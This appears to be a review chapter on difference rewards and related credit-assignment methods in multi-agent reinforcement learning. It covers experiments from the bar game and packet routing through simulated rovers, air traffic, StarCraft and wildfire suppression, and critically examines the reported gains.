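Wolpert and colleagues ran the bar game in 1999 with 168 players and a best attendance of six per night, so there were four times as many players as the seven nights could hold at that attendance. They compared the difference reward (calculated against the outcome with the player absent), the shared reward and an equal share of the night's value. Players used the same learning rate and schedule for reducing randomness under all three rewards, and the results were averaged over 50 runs.

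In one version, all seven nights counted equally. In the other, only one night counted, so the best plan sent six players on that night and kept the other 162 away from it.

| | Difference reward | Shared reward | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average G in week 2,000, all nights count | 13.05 | 6.01 | 3.25 |
| Weeks to reach the best score, all nights count | about 200 | 6,500 | not reached |
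| Weeks to reach the best score, one night counts | about 250 | 1,250 | not reached |

The highest possible G in the first version is 13.24. Players given the shared reward also reached this value eventually, which fits the proof that the two rewards have the same equilibria, but they took more than 30 times as long.

With equal shares, G fell as training went on. Players who picked their nights at random would average about 3.50, so learning from equal shares left the team slightly worse off than choosing at random. In the version where only one night counted, attending that night always gave some reward and attending the others gave none. Every player therefore had a reason to choose that night, but a night with 168 guests adds almost nothing to G.

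The shared reward trailed by less when only one night counted, probably because the other six nights then added no noise for the difference reward to remove. Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of players in this version. By week 2,000, the shared reward worked well in small teams but increasingly badly in larger ones, while the difference reward's performance barely declined.

Theory had predicted such an advantage. Wolpert and Tumer calculated that the difference reward is about 11 times as learnable as the shared reward when the players are spread evenly over the week, but their formula gives about 23 for 168 players. They call their learner "extremely primitive" and say they chose it for teaching purposes. A better learner might handle the noise in the shared reward better, so the factor of 30 may not carry over to other algorithms. Actions in the game also have no lasting effects,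 so the experiment doesn't test how difference rewards perform when they do.

### Comparison actions, temperature and team size

In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer compared difference rewards based on the null, all-ones and average actions with the shared reward in six versions of the game. Sixty players each attended on a fixed number of nights per week, from one in the first version to six in the last. In every version, each player chose from seven attendance patterns. The ideal attendance per night rose from 3 to 15 across the versions, so average attendance stayed at roughly three times the ideal. The players gave more weight to recent rewards because the other players' behaviour kept changing. The results are averages over 20 runs.

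The average action did well in all six versions. The null action did slightly worse as the number of nights rose. The all-ones action did badly when players attended on few nights, but matched the average action when they attended on six. The shared reward did poorly throughout, and its performance declined much more than the null action's as the number of nights rose.

The results for the all-ones action fit the theory that a comparison action should be close to what a player does on average. A player who attends on six nights has an average action of six-sevenths of a guest per night, which is nearly all ones. The null action is as far from that average as the all-ones action is from the average when players attend on one night, so the theory implies that it should have done equally badly. It did better, and Wolpert and Tumer do not explain why.

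A possible objection to the 1999 comparison is that it used the same schedule of randomness, or temperature, for rewards that work best at different temperatures. In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer used the best temperature they had found for each reward, and the shared reward still did poorly.

The experiments also covered a range of temperatures in the version with one night. The average action worked at almost any temperature until players were choosing nearly at random. The null action worked over a narrower range. The all-ones action and the shared reward had narrower ranges still, and lower scores even at their best temperatures. The average action is therefore safer when a designer has to guess the temperature.

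The journal version of the study, also by Wolpert and Tumer, adds a test of team size with up to about 300 players. The best attendance grew with the team so that crowding stayed similar. The shared reward was adequate in small teams but deteriorated in larger ones. All three difference rewards held up much better, though how well depended on the comparison action.

### The leader–follower game

In the bar game, players influence each other only through the rewards they learn from. Wolpert and colleagues built a second game in which some players directly control others. Each leader has two followers, who attend on the leader's night regardless of their own choices. A table gives a value for every combination of nights the three could attend, and G is the sum of these values over all leaders.

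The difference reward now depends on a guess about who affects whom. The program puts the players into groups of three and, for the comparison, moves a whole group to night 0. Suppose there are only two nights, and a leader and its followers score 1 if they are all on night 1 and 0 if they are all on night 0. The table also lists scores for combinations that can never occur, including a score of 3 for a leader on night 0 with both followers on night 1.

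If the program groups the leader with its own followers, the comparison moves all three and the subtracted score is 0. The leader then receives 1 for choosing night 1 and 0 for choosing night 0. If the program groups the leader with two strangers who are already on night 0, the comparison moves only the leader and the subtracted score is 3. The leader then receives −2 for night 1 and 0 for night 0, so it learns to take its followers to the worse night.

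Wolpert and colleagues first used a table designed to make wrong groups as harmful as possible. With the correct groups, the players reached the best score. When no leader was grouped with its followers, G started low and fell further, and random groups were hardly better. At week 500, the program regrouped each player with the two whose nights of attendance had been most similar, and G jumped to its maximum. With random tables, regrouping at week 2,000 caused a brief drop in G before the players reached the best score.

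Followers copied their leaders perfectly and the program had the correct group size, three, in advance, so this was about the easiest case for detecting influence. The shared reward would not have needed groups, because it is aligned regardless of which agents affect which. In their conclusion, Wolpert and colleagues contrast these results with those of shared and selfish rewards, but they report no runs of this game with either.

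### Packet routing against shortest paths

In many networks, each router sends its packets along whichever path is quickest for them. This shortest-path routing amounts to giving each router a selfish reward.

In *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, Wolpert, Tumer and Frank compared this method with difference rewards on two small simulated networks. Two routers each received one new packet per time step. Delay grew with the cube of the load at two of the routers and logarithmically at a third, which was a bottleneck. G was the total delay, so lower was better. All decisions about packets for the same destination earned the same difference reward, which compared the total delay with what it would have been without that destination's traffic.

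The routers could calculate this reward without a central computer. Each packet carried a running total of the differences at the routers it had passed through. Its destination added up these totals and sent the sum back to the routers that had handled the traffic.

The researchers tested two versions of the difference reward. In one, every router knew the recent load on all the others and chose the path with the best reward. In the other, each router predicted the reward from the most similar situation in its own past. The table gives the average delay per packet over 50 runs.

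| Network and load | Shortest path, full knowledge | Difference reward, full knowledge | Difference reward, learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, light | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| A, medium | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| A, heavy | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| B, light | 2.13 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| B, medium | 4.37 | 3.96 | 4.19 |
| B, heavy | 6.94 | 6.35 | 6.82 |

With full knowledge, the difference reward cut delays by 8.5% to 15%, while the learned version cut them by 2% to 6%. Wolpert and colleagues describe the learned version as at least 36% better than any learning method that estimates shortest paths, but this figure is the share of the gap between the first two columns that the learned version closed.

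To be cautious, the researchers had each learning router choose at random between the path its learner selected and the path selected by the fully informed shortest-path method. This probably held the learners back, but it also meant the routers did not rely on local information alone. The experiment did not include the shared reward, so it shows the benefit of an aligned reward over a selfish one, but not the benefit of removing noise.

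### Braess' paradox

Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, then studied networks in which adding a link slows traffic. In the fuller account of this work, Wolpert and Tumer report results for four network layouts of five to eighteen routers, averaged over 20 runs. One layout is the network from the six-driver example, which has two routes and a short link. The table gives the average cost per packet for this network.

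| Load | Shortest path, no link | Shortest path, with link | Difference reward, no link | Difference reward, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

In light traffic, the link helps under both methods. At a load of 4, it raises the cost by 21% under shortest-path routing and by less than 2% under the difference reward.

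Wolpert and Tumer tested 26 combinations of layout, cost formula and load. In their tables, the new link raised the average cost in 18 combinations under shortest-path routing and in five under the difference reward. The largest increases were 31% and 7%, respectively. They had picked layouts prone to the paradox, so 18 out of 26 is not an estimate of how common it is in real networks.

Their main claim is that the cost of shortest-path routing was up to 32% higher than the cost with the difference reward. The tables show a gap of 41% for one of the smaller networks, where the costs with the link were 8.35 for shortest-path routing and 5.93 for the difference reward.

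These results depend a good deal on what Wolpert and Tumer call "steering". In the main experiments, the learners made about half the decisions. An algorithm that knew the load on every router made the rest by maximising the difference reward directly. Without steering, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on the network in the table and worse than it on the largest network. The two other layouts needed very little steering. Wolpert and Tumer used steering to imitate a better learner than their own, because theirs only looked up the most similar past case and never explored. The experiments show that a difference reward can help a network avoid Braess' paradox, but on the largest network these learners could not do this from local information.

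As in the first routing experiment, the only rival was shortest-path routing.

### Search problems

In 2003, Wolpert and colleagues applied difference rewards to ordinary optimisation problems by assigning an agent to each variable. In bin packing, items must fit into as few bins as possible, and each agent chooses the bin for one item. The researchers compared plain simulated annealing, which tries random changes, with a hybrid in which learning agents propose the changes, and with the agents without annealing. The table gives the results for 20 items after 200 steps.

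| Method | Average bins | Runs within one bin of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward with annealing | 3.32 | 72% |
| Difference reward alone | 3.52 | 64% |
| Annealing alone | 6.00 | 0% |
| Shared reward with annealing | 7.84 | 0% |
| Shared reward alone | 7.84 | 0% |

Changing the reward made far more difference than adding annealing. Agents with the shared reward did worse than annealing without learning. Wolpert and colleagues attribute this to having tuned annealing more carefully.

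They also estimate that annealing alone would need more than 1,000 times as many steps to match the hybrid's score at step 200. Annealing had not reached that score after 15,000 steps, so they extrapolated its progress linearly, which favours annealing because its progress would normally slow down. The estimate compares steps rather than computation, and each step of the hybrid includes updating 20 learners.

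The second problem was the choice of music formats described earlier, with 100 people who each use three of the four formats. People are happier with formats they like, formats their friends use, and formats many others buy, since popularity lowers the price. Comparing a person with someone who used all four formats worked better than comparing them with someone who used none. This again fits the theory about comparison actions, because a person's average choice, three-quarters of each format, is closer to all four than to none.

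Wolpert and colleagues claim an advantage of more than two orders of magnitude over the version with no formats. They presumably mean speed, since their graph of scores after 200 steps runs only from 20,000 to 70,000, but they give no speed figures for this problem.

A third problem produced the least favourable result for the plain difference reward. Tumer and Wolpert simulated a set of faulty measuring devices, each with a fixed positive or negative error. Each agent decided whether to include its device, and the aim was to bring the average error of the included devices as close to zero as possible. With 100 devices, the aristocrat utility did best, a simple search that kept the best random selection so far came second, and the shared reward did poorly. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility's remaining error was up to 20 times smaller than the search's.

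More devices offer more ways for errors to cancel, so even random selections improve. Only the aristocrat utility improved faster than random selection, while the shared reward, the search, and the difference reward that compared an agent with an absent device did not.

The structure of G may explain part of this. In the bar game, bin packing and routing, G is a sum over nights, bins or routers, and an agent directly affects only a few of them, so most of the noise cancels. In the faulty-device problem, the value of including a device depends on the combined error of all the others, and that noise stays in the reward. The aristocrat utility has less noise than the comparison with an absent device, but the earlier calculations suggest that it only halves the number of trials an agent needs. That reduction seems too small to account for the gap, and Tumer and Wolpert offer no further explanation.

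### Gains of "orders of magnitude"

Both 2001 papers state that performance with a difference reward can be "orders of magnitude superior" to performance with the shared reward, and both cite the bar game with 168 players. In that game, learning was just over 30 times as fast with the difference reward, a gain of about one and a half orders of magnitude. G was only 2.2 times as high in week 2,000, and the advantage was gone by week 6,500, when agents with the shared reward also reached the best score. In bin packing, agents with the shared reward used 2.4 times as many bins. The factors of 20 and 1,000 reported in 2003 come from comparisons with search methods rather than with the shared reward.

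The gain should grow with the size of the team, as the trial counts for independent agents showed, so no single factor can describe it. Wolpert and Tumer say that it typically reaches orders of magnitude in systems with hundreds of agents. Their graph of team size cannot confirm this, because it shows how close each team came to the best score after a fixed time, not how long teams took to get there with each reward.

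## Experiments with simulated robots and air traffic

In the 2000s, Adrian Agogino and Kagan Tumer applied difference rewards, previously used in small games, to simulated planetary rovers and air traffic. The rovers had to act on limited sensor readings, and the air traffic was too complicated to predict the effect of an action with a simple formula.

### Exploration rovers

Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems* (2004), simulated rovers that drive across a plane and observe points of interest. At each of 15 time steps, every point adds its value, divided by the squared distance to the nearest rover, to the total score G. Distances below five units count as five so that the score cannot become infinite.

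Suppose rover A is five units from a point worth 100 and rover B is ten units from it. The point adds 100/25 = 4 to G. Without A, it would add 100/100 = 1, so A's difference reward is 3. B's difference reward is 0 because A is closer. The selfish reward in these experiments is what a rover would score alone, which is 4 for A and 1 for B.

B can now drive up to the same point or to an unobserved one worth 50. The table leaves out the small contributions from distant points.

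| B's choice | G | Selfish reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Observe the other point | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Each rover had eight sensor readings covering the points and the other rovers in four directions. A small neural network turned these readings into a movement. The rovers learned by a simple form of evolution. Each rover kept ten networks. For each episode, it picked one, usually the best, altered it at random and drove with it. It then scored the altered network by the reward the rover received and deleted its worst network.

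With ten rovers and fixed points, the difference reward did best by a wide margin. Rovers with the selfish reward quickly learned to approach points but then stopped improving, and rovers with the shared reward slowly overtook them. In a harder test with 30 rovers and a new random layout in every episode, the difference reward again did best. The selfish reward did especially badly, probably because it drew many rovers to the same valuable points.

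The alignment proof does not strictly cover this task. To calculate a rover's reward, the program removes that rover's path and leaves the other rovers' paths unchanged. But rovers sense one another, so the reward can miss part of a rover's effect on its teammates, as in the example with the door.

### Larger teams and limited sensing

In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination*, Agogino and Tumer (2008) added changing points, faulty sensors and limited communication. They also varied the team from 5 to 70 rovers, with as many points as rovers. The difference reward's advantage grew with team size. In a version where the world never reset, five rovers with selfish rewards did as well as five with the shared reward, because rovers in such a small team hardly interacted.

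Noise of 5% in the sensors and movements did little harm. Heavier noise hurt rovers using the difference reward more than the others, but they still did much better than the others even when the noise was 80% as large as the sensor reading. Selfish rovers did slightly better with more noise, which Agogino and Tumer attribute to the noise keeping them from learning some counterproductive actions.

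In another test, rovers could detect teammates only within four units, or about 1% of the area. The difference reward still worked almost as well as with full communication, because a rover needs to know only which teammate is closest to each point it observes, and distant teammates seldom matter. Apart from a dip at a radius of ten units, performance deteriorated only when the radius fell to two. Agogino and Tumer explain that a shorter radius makes the reward less aligned but more learnable, and that at ten units the loss in alignment outweighed the gain in learnability.

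Rovers with the shared reward needed a detection radius of more than 20 units to beat selfish ones. This comparison puts the shared reward at a disadvantage, because each rover calculated G from only the teammates it could detect, so the result was no longer the team's true score. If a base station had broadcast the true G, the rovers could have learned from it without detecting any teammates.

The 2008 article reports that the difference reward outperformed the shared reward by up to 400%, and the 2004 paper gives a figure of 600%. A draft of the 2008 article indicates that the 400% compares how much each reward improved on the score of rovers that move at random. In an invented example, random rovers score 600, rovers with the shared reward 650 and rovers with the difference reward 850. The improvements over random are 50 and 250, a gain of 400%, although the final score is only 31% higher.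 The draft's graph for 30 rovers covers scores from only 550 to 950, so the raw scores cannot have differed by a factor of five.

### Air traffic

Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, used FACET, a NASA simulator that the US Federal Aviation Administration and the industry also use. They assigned an agent to each of a set of ground locations called "fixes", which make up flight plans, rather than to each aircraft, which would have required more than 40,000 agents on an average day. Each agent set how many miles apart aircraft had to stay as they approached its fix. A larger separation reduces congestion further along the route but delays the aircraft behind.

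G was the negative of a weighted sum of two penalties. The delay penalty counted aircraft still in a sector of airspace after a set time, with more weight on later ones. The congestion penalty grew exponentially once the number of aircraft exceeded the sector's official capacity. In the main test, 200 aircraft passed through one congested area and 100 through another.

To compute exact difference rewards, the program simulated the traffic once with all agents' chosen separations, then once more for each agent with its separation replaced by a fixed value. With 20 agents, each episode therefore required 21 simulations. Each agent made one choice per episode without seeing the others' choices, so each extra run included all later effects of that agent's choice on the traffic. Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator uses the same idea for single time steps.

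Tumer and Agogino also found a way to avoid the extra simulations. Most of the computing time goes into predicting how many aircraft will be in each sector, while turning these counts into penalties takes microseconds. Each agent therefore keeps a table of the average count that followed each of its choices. For example, a sector with a capacity of 40 might hold 45 aircraft, when the average has been 42 after the agent's current choice and 40 across all its choices. The agent estimates that a typical choice would have led to 45 − 42 + 40 = 43 aircraft. In the study's formula, the congestion penalty is 224 for 45 aircraft and 123 for 43, so the agent's choice appears to have added 101 to the penalty at that moment.

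The table compares the methods for 20 agents and two congested areas, with equal weight on delay and congestion. A lower penalty is better.

| Method | Simulator runs | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2,100 | 639.0 |
| Shared reward | 2,100 | 412.6 |
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 277.0 |
| Estimated difference reward | 2,100 | 232.5 |
| Exact difference reward | 44,100 | 219.9 |

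With the same number of simulator runs, the exact difference reward cut the penalty by 33% compared with the shared reward, even though its agents trained for only 100 episodes instead of 2,100. The estimated difference reward cut it by 44%. Early in training, the estimates were poor and gave no advantage over the shared reward. They also rely on each aircraft being affected mainly by one agent, so that the agents' effects on the counts roughly add up.

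Tumer and Agogino report that their agents reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with the shared reward and by up to 67% compared with "a current industry approach", a search that tried random separations and kept the best set. The study did not compare the agents' decisions with those of human controllers.

When G counted only congestion, every method learned to set separations so large that they blocked all traffic.

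### Tasks that need several agents at once

In tasks that give a reward only when several agents act together, an agent's difference reward is zero until enough partners arrive. Suppose three rovers must observe a point together to earn its reward. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being there at the right time, all three will be there only once in a thousand attempts, and until then none of them learns that the point is worth visiting.

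In *D++*, Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016) proposed a remedy for such "tightly coupled" tasks. The program adds imagined copies of a rover, one at a time, until the team's score changes, and bases the D++ reward on that change. A rover therefore gets credit for being where it would be useful if it had partners.

| Rovers at the point | G | Difference reward | Copies needed | Rise in G with copies |
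|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | none help | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 0 | none help | 0 |

Once three rovers are present, adding more copies of a rover has no effect, so D++ alone would stop rewarding them. The method therefore calculates both D++ and the ordinary difference reward, and gives the rover the larger one. A fourth rover gets nothing from either, so it has an incentive to observe something else.

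Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested teams of 12 robots with ten points that each needed three or six observers. They also tested mixed teams of nine, with points that needed robots of three different types. D++ did better than both the shared reward and the plain difference reward. For the mixed teams, they plotted the results against the number of times each method evaluated G, so the extra evaluations D++ needs did not give it an unfair advantage.

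This remedy, D++, gives up alignment with the team reward G. Suppose a rover can wait at the point that needs three observers or go to another point worth 10 that it can observe alone. D++ favours waiting even if no teammate ever comes, although leaving would raise G by 10. D++ therefore relies on partners eventually arriving. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, object that shaped rewards in general still rely on agents finding suitable joint actions by chance.

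Researchers still use the rover task to study this problem. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses a version in which each point needs a minimum number of rovers and the team receives its score only at the end of an episode.

### Noise from teammates' exploration

Agents may adapt to their teammates' exploration as if it were a permanent part of the environment. Suppose ten agents each contribute between 0 and 9 units of effort, and the team does best with a total of 20. Each agent explores 10% of the time by contributing a random amount, which averages 4.5. The agents then learn to contribute a total of about 17 when they aren't exploring, because exploration raises the average total to 20. When exploration stops at the end of training, the team falls about 3 units short.

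HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEANing the Reward*, observed such a drop in performance when their agents stopped exploring. Their remedy, CLEAN rewards, replaces actual exploration with calculation. Every agent takes the action it currently thinks best, and each one privately calculates how the team would have done if it alone had acted differently:

Cᵢ = G(a₋ᵢ, bᵢ) − G(a)

Here, a is what the agents actually did and bᵢ is the alternative that agent i is considering. If the total is 17 and an agent contributes 2, it can calculate, without disturbing its teammates, that contributing 5 would have brought the total to 20.

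In a test with 1,000 agents, CLEAN rewards led to nearly optimal performance, about five times as high as with difference rewards. The task was the "Gaussian squeeze", in which G depends on the total x of all the agents' contributions:

G = x · exp(−(x − μ)²/σ²)

The score rises with the total up to a certain level and then falls steeply. The constants μ and σ set where this happens and how sharply.

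CLEAN rewards also have a weakness, because several agents may change their actions at the same time. If three agents each contribute 2 and each calculates that contributing 5 would be better, all three may switch, which raises the total from 17 to 26. The two security cameras that kept swapping rooms had the same problem.

### When agents do not know G

An agent can calculate a CLEAN reward only if it knows the formula for G and what every other agent did. *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning* (Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2015) replaces this knowledge with an estimate. Each agent learns an estimated value for each of its actions from the announced G, as in the method for estimating difference rewards in the bar game. Its approximate CLEAN reward is the estimate for an alternative action minus the estimate for a default action.

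In its simplest form, the method uses a table with one entry per action. An agent always takes the action it estimates to be best, so it gets new data only about that action. Its other estimates are left over from earlier rounds or still at their starting values.

Colby and colleagues tested estimated CLEAN rewards on the problem of choosing among faulty measuring devices, with up to 5,000 agents. The estimates outperformed both the shared reward and the difference reward at every team size. With 1,000 agents, their improvement over the difference reward was 98% of that achieved by exact CLEAN rewards. In some tests the estimates did better than the exact rewards. Colby and colleagues think this was because agents with different estimates were less likely to all change their actions at the same time.

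The results for the Gaussian squeeze were mixed. With 1,000 agents and 15 possible contributions (0 to 14), the estimated rewards performed 94% as well as exact CLEAN rewards and clearly beat difference rewards. With ten possible contributions (0 to 9), they performed only 75% as well as exact CLEAN rewards and 78% as well as difference rewards. Colby and colleagues conclude that the method is worthwhile when noise from exploration does more harm than errors in the estimates do.

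The task's settings may explain much of this reversal. With μ = 200 and σ = 400, the best total is 400, which scores about 312. If 10% of 1,000 agents explore by choosing at random among ten options, they contribute about 450 units, and the team can still score about 305 if the other agents contribute nothing. With 15 options, the exploring agents contribute about 700 units, which limits the score to about 147 however well the others have learned. Difference rewards were therefore at a severe disadvantage with 15 options, and a lower exploration rate would have removed much of that disadvantage.

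### Adding the designer's hints

A designer often knows something about a task that could save the agents time. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, added such knowledge to the difference reward by potential-based shaping, the method that fixed the example with the door. The potential Φ is higher for states that seem promising, and an agent that moves from state s to state s′ receives

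Dᵢ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Since an agent cannot change what the hints add up to over an episode, Devlin and colleagues argue that they leave the equilibria of the difference reward unchanged, although they can affect which one the agents reach.

The first test was a version of the bar game with 100 agents and five sections of a beach, each with a best attendance of seven. Agents with hints learned 23.8 times as fast as agents with the difference reward alone. But the hints assigned each agent to a section, and together they put seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, which is the best possible arrangement. The factor of 23.8 therefore reflects how much faster agents learn when the designer already knows the solution. Hints that encouraged agents to go to slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final score.

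The second test is more informative because the hint was vague. Four agents started near the centre of a grid and had to observe four points near the corners. The hint rewarded them only for moving away from the centre. Without hints, the selfish reward did as well as the difference reward on a 10-by-10 grid, and the selfish reward did significantly better on a 100-by-100 grid. Four agents rarely interfere with each other on such a large grid, so the selfish reward is nearly aligned and easy to learn from. The hint raised the score of agents with the difference reward by 196%, which put them ahead of selfish agents who received the same hint.

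Devlin and colleagues also tried a method that needs no hints from the designer. It keeps the shared reward and uses the score the team would have had without the agent as the potential. This beat the plain shared reward in both tasks. They recommend it when a designer needs a guarantee that the equilibria will match those of the shared reward, since difference rewards can change them in tasks with several steps. The potential changes as the teammates move. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee covers only fixed potentials, but Devlin and colleagues rely on a later proof that extends it to changing ones, provided that the learner evaluates each state's potential on entering the state and uses the same value on leaving.

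### From simulation to practice

All these results come from simulations. The air traffic work is the closest to practice, because FACET models real airspace and the agents use a control that air traffic managers already have. Tumer and Agogino call their method "readily deployable" for this reason, but they tested it on flight plans they had set up to cause congestion. Later experiments used historical traffic from the Chicago and New York areas, though the agents' changes to it were still simulated.

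A real rover might not need to calculate a difference reward. Agogino and Tumer expect rovers to learn in a simulator and then operate in the field using only their sensors and the trained network.

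## Neural-network learners: predicted and replayed counterfactuals

An exact difference reward needs either a formula for G or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. Foerster and colleagues had neither when they trained neural networks to fight small battles in StarCraft, a strategy game with random events that a program cannot easily reproduce. Their method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), trains a critic to predict the scores that a replay would have produced.

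### COMA: a critic in place of replay

COMA scores agent i's action by

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ π(b) · Q(s, a₋ᵢ, b)

Here s is the state of the game, and Q(s, a) is the critic's prediction of the team's total future reward after the joint action a. The sum runs over every action b available to agent i, with each term weighted by π(b), the probability that the agent's policy picks b. This is the aristocrat utility with predicted returns in place of G.

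Suppose the critic predicts 12 if a soldier shoots and 8 if it retreats, and the soldier currently shoots 75% of the time. The weighted average is 11, so shooting gets a credit of +1 and retreating gets −3.

The critic's inputs include the positions and health of all units, which the soldiers cannot observe. But the soldiers need the critic only during training, and afterwards each one acts on its own observations.

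A network with one output for every joint action would be far too large, needing 100,000 outputs for five agents with ten actions each. COMA's critic instead takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has one output for each of the agent's own actions. It therefore needs only ten outputs, and a single pass through the network supplies every number in the formula. This design requires a finite list of actions. Huang's simulated cars choose from a continuous range of steering angles, so Huang instead subtracts the prediction for one stored action.

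The StarCraft battles had three to five units on each side, and the game's own scripts controlled the enemy. All agents received the same reward, based on damage dealt and taken, with bonuses for kills and for winning. The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged over 35 training runs per method.

| Battle | Separate critics | Central critic, one baseline for all | COMA | Hand-written tactics |
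|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 58 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 19 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The methods in the third and fourth columns differ only in what they subtract. The central critic with one baseline subtracts a prediction for the whole state, while COMA subtracts a separate average for each agent. COMA's subtraction added 4 to 10 percentage points. Replacing separate critics with a central one added 13 to 27 points, so most of the improvement came from the extra information rather than the counterfactual. In the battle with mixed units, simple hand-written tactics (run into range, then all shoot the same enemy) still beat every learner.

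*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls it incorrect to base COMA's critic on the game state alone. The agents choose actions based on their observations so far, so the same state can lead to different outcomes depending on what they remember. A critic that receives only the state cannot distinguish these cases.

*Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) leaves less for the critic to predict. For each action an agent could have taken, the program calculates the immediate reward and the next state, and the critic predicts only the value of that state. In the door example, the program would calculate that the door is open, and the critic would predict that an open door is worth 3. The calculation takes little computation in the networks studied there because an agent's action changes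 only a small part of the state.

### Predicting the reward instead of the return

Castellini and colleagues argue that returns are needlessly hard to predict. Their algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, applies the subtraction to the team's reward R for a single step:

ΔRᵢ(s, a) = R(s, a) − Σ π(b) · R(s, a₋ᵢ, b)

It then scores an action by the discounted sum of these differences from that step onwards:

ΔGᵢ = Σₖ γᵏ · ΔRᵢ(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ)

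If the designer does not know the formula for R, a variant called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network to predict R. The first term is still the reward the team received, and the method uses the network only to estimate the average it subtracts from that reward.

The reward for a given state and joint action stays the same throughout training, but the return changes as the agents learn because it depends on what they all do afterwards. In the door example, the immediate reward for opening the door is always 0, but the correct prediction of the return when A opens it is 1 while B walks through a third of the time, and 3 once B always does.

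Critics such as COMA's are also trained partly on their own predictions. Their target is the next few rewards plus their current estimate of what follows, so an error in one estimate spreads to others. A reward network has an easier target, the reward that actually arrived, but it must cover just as many joint actions, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. The easier target also has a drawback. In the door example, even a perfect reward network would give A no credit for opening the door.

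Castellini and colleagues compared the methods on two 10-by-10 grid tasks, with ten runs each. In one, rovers had to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. In the other, predators earned a reward for keeping a randomly moving prey within one cell.

With three rovers, COMA and the learned difference reward both led to good policies, and the learned reward matched the exact one. Both did worse in larger teams, though the learned reward always outperformed COMA, and the exact reward worked well at every team size. In the predator task, the learned reward did about as well as the exact one at every team size, while COMA with five or eight predators did worse than agents that learned independently from the shared reward. The researchers tuned the learning rates with three agents and reused them for larger teams, which may have hurt some methods more than others.

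Castellini and colleagues measured the networks' errors to explain the results. In the rover task, the reward network's errors grew with team size mainly for randomly chosen situations and actions, many of which the agents rarely encountered in training. The subtraction also uses these predictions, because it averages over actions the agent did not take. COMA's critic made larger errors, even in situations the agents often encountered. In the predator task, its errors became very small in larger teams, yet the agents learned badly. The critic had apparently learned to accurately predict the results of a poor policy.

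The kind of error also matters. Noise added to the rewards used in the average mostly cancelled out when it was equally likely to be positive or negative. Blanking out some of the rewards did more damage, particularly in the rover task, where almost every step has a reward.

### Replay against prediction in simulated wildfires

In the tests with rovers and predators, COMA and Dr.Reinforce differed in their learning algorithm as well as in how they assigned credit. Moghaddasi kept the algorithm fixed in the wildfire simulator, training all agents with multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), a common algorithm that normally uses the shared reward and a central critic. In the simulator, four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire for up to 100 steps. At each step, an agent picks one of 20 combinations of a movement and a way of suppressing the fire.

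Moghaddasi trained eight teams for each type of feedback, using the same eight random seeds, and tested every team on the same thirty new fires. The burn score is the time each cell spent burning, capped and averaged over the map. The table gives the mean of the middle four of the eight scores, and lower scores are better.

| Feedback | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Difference reward, by replay | 20.9% |
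| Selfish reward | 24.7% |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The selfish reward counted the cells an agent treated that were burning or next to a burning cell. It was a stronger baseline than the shared reward, but it rewarded two agents for treating the same cell and rewarded work that saved nothing. For every seed, the difference reward led to less burning than any of the other three types of feedback.

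The size of the gain was less consistent. The lead over the shared reward ranged from 0.8 to 9.5 percentage points across individual seeds, and the 95% interval for the average lead was 3.7 to 7.7 points. On one test fire, chosen in advance, crews trained with the difference reward stayed at the fire's edge and put it out by step 69, with a burn score of 4%. When crews were trained with the shared reward or the critic, the fire spread until step 100 and the burn score was about 18%.

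The simulator could favour these difference rewards because it gives ground crews unlimited water that puts out a burning cell at once. Each replay lasts one step, so an agent gets credit only for the burning it prevents immediately, whereas a fireline (a strip cleared to bare soil) may not stop anything until the fire reaches it several steps later. Moghaddasi therefore retrained the teams under changed rules. When each crew had to refill after eight uses of water, the difference reward still beat the shared reward by 5.2 points. Another version let crews start firelines from burned ground as well as from the map edge or an existing line. With both changes, the scores were 11.3% for the difference reward, 17.5% for the selfish reward and 21.2% for the shared reward. The difference reward again did better for every seed in each comparison.

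A new round of training under the original rules gave 19.3% for the difference reward, compared with 20.9% before, and its lead over the shared reward was 7.3 points, up from 5.8. The difference reward led both times, so its advantage is more certain than the size of that advantage.

An earlier set of policies, trained under slightly looser rules for aircraft, was tested on larger fires, fires that started in several places, and different aircraft resources. Among the trained policies, those trained with difference rewards did best in every case. A scripted strategy with full knowledge of the fire and all positions beat them when there were three separate fires and when there were more aircraft.

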